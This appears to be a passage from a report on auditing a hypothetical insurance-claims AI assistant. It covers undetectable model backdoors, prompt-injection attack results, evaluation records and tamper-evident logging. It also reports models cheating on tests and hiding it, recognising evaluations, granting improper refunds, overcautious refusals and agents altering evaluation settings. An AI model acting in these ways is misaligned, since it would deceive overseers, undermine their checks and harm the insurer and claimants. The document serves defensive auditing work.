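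"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories, so that a reviewer who only submits inputs and reads outputs has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The paper also proves that, for two simple types of model, even a reviewer who has all the weights and the training data can't tell whether there is a backdoor.

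"Can't" has the same meaning here as in cryptography. Any practical method for telling the two models apart would also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. If that belief is wrong, the guarantee fails. The second result doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way, but it rules out an inspection method that works on every model.

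In the second result, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed method and the genuine data but tampers with the random numbers used in training, so searching the data would not reveal the backdoor. No inspection of the model could rule out this kind of backdoor either, but a verifier can rule it out if they know that the agreed program ran on the agreed data with random numbers the trainer did not choose.

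A record of the random seed must also show who chose the numbers and how, because tampered numbers look random and the backdoor stays undetectable even after the trainer reveals the numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply them, or that several parties, at least one of them honest, could generate them together. If an outside company fine-tuned the assistant in secure hardware, the auditor could provide the seed. This works when the company supplies only computing power. If the company also designs the training method, it could hide a backdoor elsewhere. The insurer also has no such evidence for the assistant's base model.

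Backdoors planted only through poisoned examples are easier to deal with. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that an attacker can't hide the trigger rule cryptographically if it enters training only through the labels on those examples. The attacker can plant the rule only if the training procedure can learn it from the poisoned examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can then run the same procedure to learn it too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof.

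The proof assumes that the defender already has inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, but a defender who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have any. If an investigation later identifies the 50 false claims, the defender can get the examples the fraudster used from the stored training set. This is a good reason to keep the data itself as well as its hash.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

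*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that some backdoors can be removed without anyone detecting them. It compares this to washing with soap, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a faulty calculator. Suppose it adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, starting again at 0 after 99, and is wrong on 15% of questions. Someone who wants 7 + 5 picks a random number, say 30, and asks three other questions:

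7 + 30 = 37

5 − 30 = 75

37 + 75 = 12

The random number cancels out. An attacker may have corrupted the answer to 7 + 5, but the user never asks that question. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

The method needs a task with a suitable mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of it work for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain kinds of formula, such as linear functions and polynomials. Nobody has such a formula for whether an insurance claim deserves payment, and there is no obvious way to split a claim for a burst pipe into random questions whose answers combine into the right decision.

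Other ways of neutralising a backdoor are less certain to work. The 2022 paper shows that some undetectable backdoors survive further training. It also analyses adding random noise to each input, which works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

The insurer can still limit the damage with controls outside the model. For example, the payment service could require staff approval before making any payment that would take a repair firm above a fixed monthly limit. This rule would apply whether the assistant had a backdoor, had learned from a bad label or had made a mistake. It would delay some legitimate payments, and a fraudster who learned the limit could stay just below it.

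## Recording tests so that others can check the results

Clean training data and a verified model file don't show how often release 3 pays wrongly. The insurer has to test for that, and people who rely on the result need a way to check it. Suppose the test report is one line, "1,998 of 2,000 claims correct". That is within the limit of one error per 1,000, but a reviewer can't tell whether the grader missed ten other errors or someone dropped 40 claims on which the assistant crashed.

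### What to keep besides the score

A good test record lets a second team repeat the test and, if its result differs, work out why. Much of the list below follows *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU.

| What to keep | What a reviewer can find out |
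|---|---|
| Hashes of the model, instructions and connecting code; who ran the model, and at what numerical precision | Whether the score belongs to release 3 or to a compressed copy |
| Every prompt, setting and tool, including any internet access | Whether the assistant had help that it won't have in service |
| The result for each claim | Whether the errors cluster, for example in claims with photographs |
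| Full transcripts, with each tool call and reply | Whether the assistant reached a right answer for a bad reason |
| The grader's version, instructions and decisions | Whether the grader applied an old policy wording |
| The number of repeats and the result of each | Whether the assistant treats the same claim the same way twice |
| Excluded claims, the reasons, and the date of the rule | Whether the team discarded failures |
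| How the team kept test claims out of training and tuning | Whether the assistant had already seen the answers |

A model's name is not enough to identify its version. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some hosting companies replace a model's weights without notice and keep the same name.

The grader is often another language model, so evaluators need to compare a sample of its decisions with human ones. They can't use a grader that is wrong 1% of the time to confirm that a system's error rate is one in 1,000.

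Repeats matter because the same model can give different answers to the same question. If the assistant gets a claim right on 90% of attempts, it gets it right five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the record should state whether the score measures single attempts or five in a row. Repeats don't replace new claims, because five runs on 2,000 claims give 10,000 results but cover only 2,000 situations.

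How testers count unusual runs can greatly change a result. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Leaving out the cheating runs gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these a robust measurement, but it published all three, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the rule. The insurer should decide how to count crashes and timeouts before it sees the results.

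Test claims can also influence the system without entering the training data. If engineers adjust the assistant's instructions until it does well on the 2,000 claims, its final score on them is too optimistic. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for a first look, 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and 20–30% for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand. With 2,000 claims, that would leave the insurer only 400 to 600 for the final test, in which an assistant exactly at the limit would usually make no errors. The insurer should therefore keep all 2,000 for the final test and find other claims for tuning.

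An outside body can hold the test items. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST started a programme in 2026 that tests models on data they have not been exposed to.

### Why the number of variants matters

Luck probably raised the score of the best of the insurer's five training runs. The same is true when engineers try many versions of the instructions or settings, and the effect grows with the number of versions.

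Suppose a team tests N equally good variants. Each is right on a share p of all possible items, the team tests each on n items, and their errors are independent. Then, roughly:

expected excess of the best score = E(N) × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The square root is the typical random error in one score. E(N) is the expected value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. For 100 variants that are each truly 90% accurate, tested on 1,000 items:

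√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

2.51 × 0.0095 ≈ 0.024

The best variant is expected to score about 92.4%, which is 2.4 percentage points too high. (This figure uses a bell-curve approximation, and an exact calculation gives about 2.3.) The excess is smaller when variants are tested on the same items, because they tend to fail on the same hard ones. A reviewer can't estimate the excess unless the record gives the number of variants.

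Selection is especially misleading when errors are rare. Suppose the assistant really makes two wrong payments per 1,000 claims, which is twice the limit. In a test of 2,000 claims it would make four on average, but by luck it would make two or fewer, and pass, about 24% of the time. If the team writes ten equally poor sets of instructions and tests each on its own 2,000 claims, the chance that at least one passes is

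1 − (1 − 0.238)¹⁰ ≈ 93%

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that it let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. To see how much scores could differ by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

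The researchers had no access to Meta's private scores, so the study doesn't show how much Meta gained. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the leaderboard. Their experiment with identical copies is still good evidence that anyone who can submit repeatedly and hide the worse results has an advantage.

The insurer should log every trial automatically, including abandoned ones, and label each log as debugging, tuning or final. It should also retest the winning version on new claims.

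### What a robustness test has to state

Others can check a result such as "correct on 99% of reworded claims" only if the testers record who reworded the claims and how much the wording changed. Testers need to report a separate result for each kind of distribution shift or disturbance, along with its severity and how they produced it. They also have to confirm that the right answer stayed the same. If a rewording drops the date of a leak, the policy may no longer cover the claim, in which case a refusal would be correct.

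The record of an attack should give the threat model and the attack budget, which is the number of attempts, the time and the computing power the attacker had. Many tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text the model reads, as in the doctored invoice.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the attack budget matters. In campaigns of 500 rounds, the strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed. A test that stopped at 200 rounds would have found no serious weakness in them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the full budget.

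The record also has to state whether the attacker adapted. A fixed attack comes from a list written in advance, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes each attempt based on what failed before. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that had looked strong. One marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% against both defences.

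Other defences have failed in the same way. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a separate study in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight published defences more than half the time. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), fixed attacks compromised a web-browsing agent protected by the SnapGuard defence in 15.9% of cases, while adaptive attacks did so in 80.6%.

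Some defences do better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that works outside the model. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive ones 2.6%. The adaptive attack used one handwritten template, so a more inventive attacker might succeed more often. In the 500-round campaigns, a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. These results give some support to controls outside the model, such as the insurer's monthly limit on payments to a repair firm.

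An entry for release 3 might state that the attacker could edit invoices, knew the wording of the assistant's instructions, saw only whether each claim was paid, and had 500 attempts at each of 80 claims. A reviewer can see from this entry that the result doesn't cover an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts at a claim or who works for the insurer.

### What certified robustness adds

An attack test can show only that particular attackers failed. Certified robustness means there is a proof that no change within a defined set, even one nobody has tried, can alter the system's answer to a given input.

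A very simple fraud filter shows how such a proof works. Suppose the filter computes a score of 3a − 2b from two measurements, a and b, and flags a claim if the score is above zero. If an attacker can change each measurement by at most 0.05, the score can move by at most

3 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.25

A claim with a score of 0.4 will therefore stay flagged whatever the attacker does within those limits, but a claim with a score of 0.1 might not.

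Large neural networks are much harder to analyse exactly. One alternative, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The more decisive the vote, the larger the change that provably can't alter the answer:

certified distance = noise level × z

Here z comes from the bell curve and depends on the share of votes for the winning answer. It is about 2.33 if the true share is 99%. Because the share is estimated from a sample of noisy copies, the certificate holds only with a stated high probability.

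For a photograph whose colour values run from 0 to 1, a noise level of 0.25 gives a certified distance of about 0.58, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A small photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so a change spread evenly over them could alter each by only about 0.0015 before exceeding the certified distance. That is less than half of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Cropping the photograph or taking it from another angle would normally exceed the certified distance.

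For text, the set might be every version made by replacing listed words with listed synonyms. If ten words in a claim each have four alternatives, the set contains 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, versions, far more than anyone could test one by one. But it excludes versions with a new sentence added at the bottom of an invoice, which is how a fraudster would probably attack.

A certified decision can still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that the decision is stable under a set of changes to the input. The test record should therefore give the set of changes, the share of inputs that received a certificate, and the accuracy on those inputs. If the method adds noise, the certificate applies only to a system that adds the same noise when deployed.

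### Searching the transcripts

Many errors in a test show up only when someone reads what the system did. Inspect, an open-source framework, runs tests and saves the prompts, answers, tool calls and scores in logs that others can reopen. Docent uses language models to search thousands of transcripts for behaviour the user describes. Kapoor and colleagues used it on their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for which they ran nine models on nine benchmarks. They published the logs of all 21,730 runs, so outsiders can search them for problems nobody was looking for at the time.

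Some of the errors made scores too high. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) had found the answer key online. One ready-made agent for the airline customer-service benchmark included real test items among its worked examples, which the team discovered only after paying for the runs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed a hacking test without using the software flaw the test was about. It kept sending the server random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

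Other errors had made scores too low. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) examines a surprisingly poor result on a set of hacking challenges. In several transcripts the agent had refused to carry out a key step, often because it considered the step "too dangerous", so the low score reflected unwillingness as well as inability.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, show how transcripts can expose faulty tasks like those in the airline benchmark. They first looked at tasks that almost every agent failed and that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones, which suggests a faulty task. They then had language models compare each transcript with the reference answer, and checked the results by hand. Nine tasks contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous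 instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents got right in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Transcripts can also reveal differences in harm between systems with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on the airline tasks. But Kirgis and colleagues found that, in 13 tasks where the customer pushed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. This difference may matter more than the overall score to an insurer choosing a base model.

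Transcripts can reveal differences between test set-ups. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI says it learned this from the others' published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow internet access.

Searching for particular words is an easy way to start, but it misses a lot. Dubois and colleagues searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and found that models also refused in many other ways. CAISI had several language models review each transcript and told them what the intended solution was. It began with reviewers that flagged too much, then used human checks to refine their instructions.

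The insurer could do something similar. Reading 2,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take staff 167 hours. If a language model flagged 100 of them, staff could read those and a random 100 of the rest in about 17 hours. The random sample would give some indication of how much the model misses, though it could easily contain none of the rare errors. The transcripts contain claimants' personal data, so outside reviewers would need controlled access or anonymised copies. The software around the assistant should record the transcripts, since an assistant that could edit its own transcripts might falsify them.

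### When a model recognises a test

The insurer wants to use test results to predict how the assistant will handle real claims. This works only if the assistant behaves the same way in tests as it does with real claims. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

Very small details can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues describe a test of harmful behaviour in which error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed only later that this had revealed the test to the model. The insurer's AI system might recognise test claims from reference numbers that begin with "TEST", or from a payment service that accepts every payment instantly.

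Evaluators can look for test awareness by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. If evaluators see such reasoning, they should report it with the score. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the International Network describes measuring this unspoken awareness as an open research problem.

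Findings about cheating suggest that a model's silence about a problem is weak evidence that the problem is absent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined in its hacking tests had sometimes tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning. When asked afterwards, they did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI caught these attempts by examining the models' actions, but its automated monitor may have missed some, so AISI treats its counts as minimums. Test awareness is harder to detect this way because a model that is only more careful during a test may do nothing suspicious.

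A more direct check is to change only the clues. The insurer could run the same 2,000 claims twice, once with obvious test markings and once with ordinary reference numbers and realistic replies from the payment service. Suppose the assistant makes two wrong payments in the first run and nine in the second. If repeat runs show the same gap, the first score measures only how the assistant behaves when it can tell it is being tested.

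Similar results in both runs would rule out a large effect from those markings. The assistant might still respond to a clue nobody thought to remove, such as every test claim being several months old. Even a carefully recorded test therefore doesn't directly measure performance in service, so the insurer also needs records of the assistant's decisions on real claims.

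## Logging the system in operation

Staff rechecking a sample of last month's payments find that the assistant paid £100 too much on a claim for a burst pipe. The payment log records the amount, date and account, which are enough to confirm the error but not to explain it. The model may have misread the invoice, the policy database may have supplied an old document, or someone may have changed the assistant's instructions. To find out which, the insurer needs a trace, which is a linked, time-ordered record of every step the system took on one task.

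### A trace of one claim

A trace consists of records called spans, one for each operation, such as a search or a call to the payment service. Each span contains its start and end times, details of the operation, the trace's identifier and usually the identifier of the span that started it. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the sequence of operations, even if several ran at once.

A shortened trace for the burst pipe might look like this (the excess is the part of a loss that the claimant bears):

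| Time | Part of the trace | Entry | Robustness question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Oct, 09:14:02 | Input reference | Claim 48213: typed, English, household policy, one photograph; hashes of the form, photograph and invoice | Was the claim inside the operating domain? |
| 09:14:02 | Versions | Release 3; hash of the weights; prompt version 12 | Did the tested system handle the claim? |
| 09:14:02 | Permissions | May read policies and pay up to £2,000; may not edit policies | How much could an attacker have done through the assistant? |
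| 09:14:03 | Retrieved document | Household policy wording, edition 6 | Did the assistant have the rules that applied that day? |
| 09:14:04 | Model call | Full input and settings; answer: covered, £1,240 less £250 excess = £990 | Did the model cope with this wording and this photograph? |
| 09:14:06 | Tool call | Pay £990 under reference 48213; no reply after 10 seconds | Did a connected part fail? |
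| 09:14:17 | Tool call | Same request and reference; reply: already paid | Did the assistant recover without paying twice? |
| 09:14:18 | Output | £990 paid; letter sent | What did the system actually do? |
| 3 Nov | Human correction | Edition 7 applied, with a £350 excess; correct payment £890 | Was the result wrong, and by how much? |

The model's sum was correct for edition 6, but edition 7 had taken effect on 1 October and the database was still supplying edition 6. The team might have blamed the model and retrained it if the log had not recorded which document was retrieved. They can also use that log entry to search for every other claim since 1 October that used edition 6.

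The trace doesn't show why the model gave its answer. The insurer can log the reasoning the model writes before it answers, but AISI's findings on cheating are a reason not to treat that text as a full account.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Shared field names let people search records from different programs together. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names and formats for the data programs emit about their own operation, and now has conventions for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agent runs, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single operations such as a model call or a document search.

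The conventions grade each field by how strongly they require it. For an agent run:

| Level | Examples of fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation; provider of the model |
| Required under stated conditions | Model requested; agent's name and version; data source; random seed; type of error |
| Recommended | Model that actually answered; temperature; number of tokens; reason the model stopped |
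| Opt-in | Instructions, inputs, outputs and tool definitions |

For a document search, the query and the list of retrieved documents are also opt-in. An insurer that kept the default settings could record that the assistant searched the policy database on 12 October, but not that it received edition 6. If the insurer switched on the document list, it would still have to put the edition number or a hash in the document identifier, because the example in the conventions lists only identifiers and relevance scores.

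The model requested and the model that answered have separate fields because they can differ. A program may ask for a general name such as "gpt-4" and get an answer from a dated version. The provider field is less dependable. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, and OpenTelemetry warns that the recording software may therefore enter "openai" when another company ran the model. All of these fields hold names, so the insurer itself needs to add the hash of the weights. It also needs to add the permissions, because the agent-run conventions have no field for them.

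OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines two further records. One holds the inputs and outputs of a model call, and a team can store it separately from the trace, for instance in a database that fewer people can access. The other holds a later judgement of an answer, with a score, a label such as "incorrect" and an explanation. The insurer could use this second record for the correction of 3 November, because it links to the original model call and leaves the earlier entries unchanged.

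The conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from there by 21 August. Older recording tools keep using the earlier field names unless someone switches them over, so two programs in the same system may use different names for the same thing. The insurer should log the version of the conventions along with the data.

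### The two logging standards

OpenTelemetry's conventions specify how to record events, while two formal standards address which events to record. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for any AI system, and EN 18229-1 is a European draft intended to help companies meet the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems.

CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of the international draft, lists three groups of events that should trigger a log entry. The last column gives invented examples for the claims assistant.

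| Source of the trigger | Events in the draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlying inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes | The payment service does not reply |
| Automated monitoring | Attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the operating domain, model drift | A claim arrives in Polish |
| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits | A claims handler reverses a payment |

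According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, the draft says that the log entry for an error should include the severity, the failed operation, any retries or fallback, and how the system recovered, as well as an error code. Those details would show that the assistant tried the £990 payment twice. The draft doesn't prescribe a fixed format, but an annex gives an example.

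It also concedes that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that what is important changes with use. An insurer might start recording the edition of the policy wording in its traces only after the first overpayment, and would then have no record of the edition for earlier claims.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. Including missing changes is useful for robustness to faults. If a payment confirmation never arrives, there is no message to store, so the insurer's software has to start a timer and write a log entry when the time runs out.

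The European draft requires a provider, roughly the company that puts the system on the market or into use under its own name, to log events that help to analyse hazardous situations, reveal substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after release, and let the organisation using the system monitor it. The logs should allow an authority to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

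The draft limits "harm" to damage to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights. Overpaying a claimant by £100 is neither. An insurer that chose which events to log by considering only hazards could therefore comply and still lack the records to check whether it was meeting its limit of one wrong payment per 1,000 claims.

Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical specification, and the European one builds on it and links it to the AI Act. By early June 2026, the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for public comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now lists the international standard as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, but still lists the German adoption as a project.

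EN 18229-1 is further behind. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months after the due date on CEN's project page. The page gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional package of measures" that the European standards bodies adopted in October 2025 to speed up their AI standards. After publication, the European Commission reviews each standard before companies that follow it can be presumed to comply with the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. The insurer can use both texts as checklists now, but it should expect the details of the European one to change.

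### Joining records from several suppliers

The insurer may run the model on a rented server, send photographs to an outside image-reading service and pay through a bank's software. Each supplier records its own part of the claim, with its own identifiers, clock, field names and deletion schedule. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure among the main difficulties in monitoring deployed AI systems. They cite research finding that developers, hosting companies and providers each hold only part of the information, and other work finding that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent them from sharing it.

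Suppose the bank's log has no claim numbers, so the insurer tries to match payments by time and amount. If the assistant makes 10,000 payments in a 40-hour week, it makes about four a minute. If the two clocks may differ by up to 30 seconds in either direction, each entry in the insurer's log has about four candidates in the bank's. The amount usually identifies the right one, but it may not after a storm, when many claimants may receive the same standard emergency payment. Clock differences can also make a payment appear to come before the request for it.

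A better method is to create one trace identifier when the claim arrives and send it with every request. Trace Context, a W3C standard, defines a format for this. This method works only if each supplier stores the identifier and passes it on, and some suppliers start a new trace instead. The insurer's contracts should therefore require suppliers to store and pass on the identifier, and should state how long each supplier keeps its records and who may see them. The insurer also needs to test the arrangement with a few trial claims, or it may not discover a broken link until an investigation.

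### Why a replay may give a different answer

To investigate a wrong decision, engineers may replay it by running the recorded input through the system again. Many expect the same answer if they set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token, and at zero the model always takes the highest-scoring token.

In practice the output still varies at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. They ran the same request 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as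 "New York City".

The same request can produce different outputs because of the rounding problem that also makes training runs hard to repeat. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, which affects how the results are rounded. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and every later token depends on the one chosen. An ordinary trace doesn't record the size of the group, which depends on how busy the server is.

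Such differences can affect an answer's correctness as well as its wording. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) varied the type and number of GPUs and the number of inputs processed together. One reasoning model's accuracy changed by up to nine percentage points, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. When the Thinking Machines team fixed the order of the arithmetic regardless of group size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the fix. The insurer could accept that slowdown on its own server but usually can't require a hosting company to apply the fix. Recording the seed doesn't solve the problem, since the OpenTelemetry conventions describe requests with the same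 seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

A replay also has to use the recorded documents and the recorded replies from each tool, because the policy database may have changed since October and the payment service must not pay the claim again. This works until the model does something it didn't do the first time, such as asking for another document. The trace has no reply to that request, so the replay can't faithfully reproduce the original run from that point on.

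The insurer should replay a disputed claim many times and count the outcomes. Suppose the wrong decision was as rare as the "New York City" answer, at eight in 1,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100 replays is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

So 100 replays without the fault would be weak grounds for doubting the original record or concluding that the fault has gone away.

### Logging everything, a sample, or only unusual cases

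A team that counts errors from its logs needs to know how claims got into them. The three usual policies lead to different mistakes.

Logging every claim gives the most complete basis for a count, but the count can still be biased. The logging software may drop entries when it can't keep up, which is most likely in busy periods. After a storm, the lost entries would come from the week with the most photographs and probably the most errors, so the insurer should also log how many entries the software drops.

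Random sampling costs less and doesn't favour any kind of claim, but it captures few rare events. If the insurer keeps 5% of traces, it keeps 1,000 a week. At the limit of 20 wrong payments a week, the sample will contain one of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. When staff later investigate a particular claim, there is a 95% chance that its trace wasn't kept.

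Sampling also has to be consistent across the system. If the insurer and the bank each keep records of a random 5% of claims, chosen independently, only 0.25% of claims, or 50 a week, will appear in both sets. The usual remedy is to decide once, when a claim arrives, whether to keep its records, and pass that decision on with the trace identifier.

A decision made at the start of a task about whether to keep its trace can't depend on how the claim turned out. The fields that OpenTelemetry suggests for early sampling decisions include the type of operation, the model requested and the server's address, none of which shows whether a payment failed. The insurer could instead hold each trace until the task ends and then decide, but that would still be too early for the £100 overpayment, which staff found three weeks later. It could also hold all full traces for, say, 60 days before discarding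 any.

Logging on a trigger keeps traces only when something looks unusual, such as an error, a large payment or a complaint. This finds faults efficiently but gives a misleading picture of how common they are. Suppose a system handles 20,000 claims a week and makes 20 wrong payments, an error rate of 0.1%. The triggers select 500 claims, including 15 of the wrong payments. Among the logged claims, 3% are wrong, which is 30 times the true rate. Dividing the 15 known errors by all 20,000 claims gives 0.075%, which is too low because the log has no traces of the other five.

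A combination works better. The insurer can keep a short record of every claim, with its versions, amount and outcome, and full traces for all triggered claims plus a random 5% of the other 19,500. To estimate the total, it counts each error found in the random part as 20, because each of those claims had a one-in-20 chance of selection:

estimated wrong payments = errors in triggered claims + errors in the sample ÷ 0.05

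If there are 15 errors among the triggered claims, the estimate is 15 when the sample contains no errors and 35 when it contains one. The method gives the right answer of 20 on average, but a single week's estimate is very uncertain.

This calculation is possible only if the log records each trace's chance of selection. The insurer must also record the date of every change to the triggers. If someone lowers the threshold for a "large" payment on 1 June, the number of logged errors may rise in June even if the assistant has not become worse.

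### Making changes to the log detectable

An ordinary log file offers little protection against the people who run the system, because an administrator who caused a wrong payment could delete its entry without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log lets others detect if entries are later changed or deleted. The insurer can build one in four steps.

**Link the entries.** In a hash chain, the software hashes each entry together with the hash before it:

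h₁ = hash(entry 1)

h₂ = hash(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = hash(h₂, entry 3)

h₄ = hash(h₃, entry 4)

If someone alters entry 2, then h₂, h₃ and h₄ all change. An auditor who noted h₄ earlier can recompute the chain and see the difference. But an administrator who controls the whole log can alter entry 2 and recalculate every later hash, or cut off the last few entries. The chain is useful only if someone else has a copy of a recent hash.

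**Single entries should be easy to check.** To check one old entry in a chain, an auditor has to work through all the entries after it. The Merkle tree, which also speeds up the hashing of large model files, avoids this. Four entries from the burst-pipe trace serve as an example: A is the retrieval of edition 6, B is the model's answer, C is the payment and D is the letter.

left = hash(hash(A), hash(B))

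right = hash(hash(C), hash(D))

root = hash(left, right)

Suppose the auditor holds the root and wants to check the payment. The insurer sends entry C, hash(D) and the left-hand hash. The auditor hashes C, combines that hash with hash(D) to get the right-hand hash, and then combines the left-hand and right-hand hashes. If the result equals the root, C was in the log when the insurer computed the root. If someone has changed the payment from £990 to £890, the result won't match.

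The auditor never sees the model's answer or the letter, which helps protect the claimant. Someone could still guess the text of a short entry and check the guess against its hash, so the software should add a secret random value to each entry before hashing it. The method also scales well, since the insurer needs to send at most 15 hashes to prove that an entry is in a log of 20,000.

**External timestamps.** Every hour, the insurer sends the latest root to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The insurer can then no longer pass off rewritten older entries as the originals. It can still alter anything logged since the last timestamp, which is up to about 120 claims if the week's 20,000 are spread evenly.

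A timestamp shows that a version of the log existed, but not that it was the only version. A dishonest insurer could keep two logs, get timestamps for both and later produce the more flattering one. To prevent this, the insurer should send every root, in numbered order, to an outside party that accepts only one per hour. The outside party should also require proof that each new log contains the old one unchanged. A Merkle tree can supply this proof in a few hashes.

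**The assistant should not write its own log**, just as it should not write its own test transcripts. The insurer can place a gateway between the assistant and its tools. All requests and replies pass through the gateway, which sends copies to a separate machine where the assistant has no account. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 allows a logging component either inside the AI system or linked to it, so a company could follow the draft without this separation. The separation has become more important as agents gain wider access. OpenAI says that in July 2026 its own agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers.

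None of these steps can reveal an event that never entered the log. If an engineer pays a claim through a manual route that bypasses the gateway, every hash will still match. The insurer can look for such gaps by comparing the log with a record that someone else keeps. If the bank statement shows 10,012 payments and the log shows 10,009, the log is missing three. Software can detect a logger that has stopped by sending it a marked test entry every minute and raising an alarm when one fails to appear in the log.

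The hashes also can't reveal an entry that was false from the start. If someone saves the text of edition 6 under the name "edition 7", the log will preserve the wrong edition number. A hash of the document itself would expose this error only if the insurer had a trustworthy hash of the real edition 7 to compare it with. The insurer also needs protected backups, because detecting a deletion doesn't restore the entry.

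### Privacy, retention and cost

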